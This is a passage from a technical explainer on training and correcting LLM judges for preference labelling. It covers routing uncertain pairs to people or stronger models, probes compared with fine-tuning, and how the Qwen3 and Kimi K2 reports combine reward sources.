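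Whether routing pays depends on why the judge is uncertain. If a team sends a share *s* of the pairs to people, agreement with a randomly chosen person rises by

$$s\,(a_{\text{people}}-a_{\text{judge}})$$

where both agreement rates apply only to the pairs it sends. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 58% of its least certain fifth. If people agree with one another on 75% of those pairs, routing them adds 3.4 points. If people agree on only 60%, it adds 0.4, because the judge was uncertain about questions that also divide people. For 50,000 pairs at $1 per human label, the team would pay an extra $10,000 in either case.

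Mukherjee and Sitaram's results suggest that the difficult case is common. They let the system decide pairs without a human only if those decisions were right at least 90% of the time. It decided every pair in RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in the easy part of RewardBench, but none in the harder, more subjective sets, so routing saves the least human work where judges are weakest.

People are too slow to label pairs during training, but a stronger judge can do it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system in which a trained reward model scores most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a larger reasoning model. This was more accurate than passing on the same number of pairs at random. For datasets built in advance, *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), by Miranda and colleagues, trains a model to predict which pairs would benefit most from human labels.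 Reward models trained on the resulting mix of human and model labels did better than those trained on either kind alone.

### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning can teach the judge new distinctions, but it can also damage abilities it already had. The table compares fine-tuning with a probe trained on the same labels. The first two rows come from Mukherjee and Sitaram, and the others come from the label-propagation study, which used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

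| Labels and test | Prompted judge | Probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 labels, average of three benchmarks | 55.0% | 63.4% | 72.4% |
| 3,349 labels, four benchmarks, one 24B judge | 70.0% | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| 500 labels, HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| 500 labels, Nectar | 49.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| 500 labels, UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Neither fine-tuning nor the probe is consistently better. In the first row, the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. On safety pairs, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the probe lowered it to 59.2%. In the second row, the team trained all 23.6 billion weights with untuned standard settings. Accuracy on safety pairs fell from 71.6% to 56.9%, which accounts for the poor overall result. Without those pairs, fine-tuning improved accuracy slightly, but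 less than the probe did.

Maiya and colleagues also found that probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 5,000 labels. They expect fine-tuning to win with enough labels. Which method wins probably depends on the task and the training settings as much as on the number of labels, since fine-tuning won one comparison with only 256 labels.

These tests trained the model to give a verdict or a score directly. The same labels may improve the judge more if it also learns to reason, as Mahan and colleagues' trained judge and the Think-J experiments suggest. A probe is still a sensible first step because it takes under a minute to fit to 500 labels once the hidden states are available, and if it fails, the judge is unchanged. With either approach, the team needs to hold out some labels to check whether the correction worked.

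### What developers combine

Recent technical reports describe training runs that combine several sources of reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, lists three for the model's general reinforcement learning stage. Fixed rules check requirements such as format. A prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the policy's answer with a reference answer when one exists. A reward model trained on human preference data scores answers to the questions that have no reference.

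Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Moonshot AI first fine-tuned it on preference data to prepare it for judging. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that what it learns there can improve its judgments on tasks without them.
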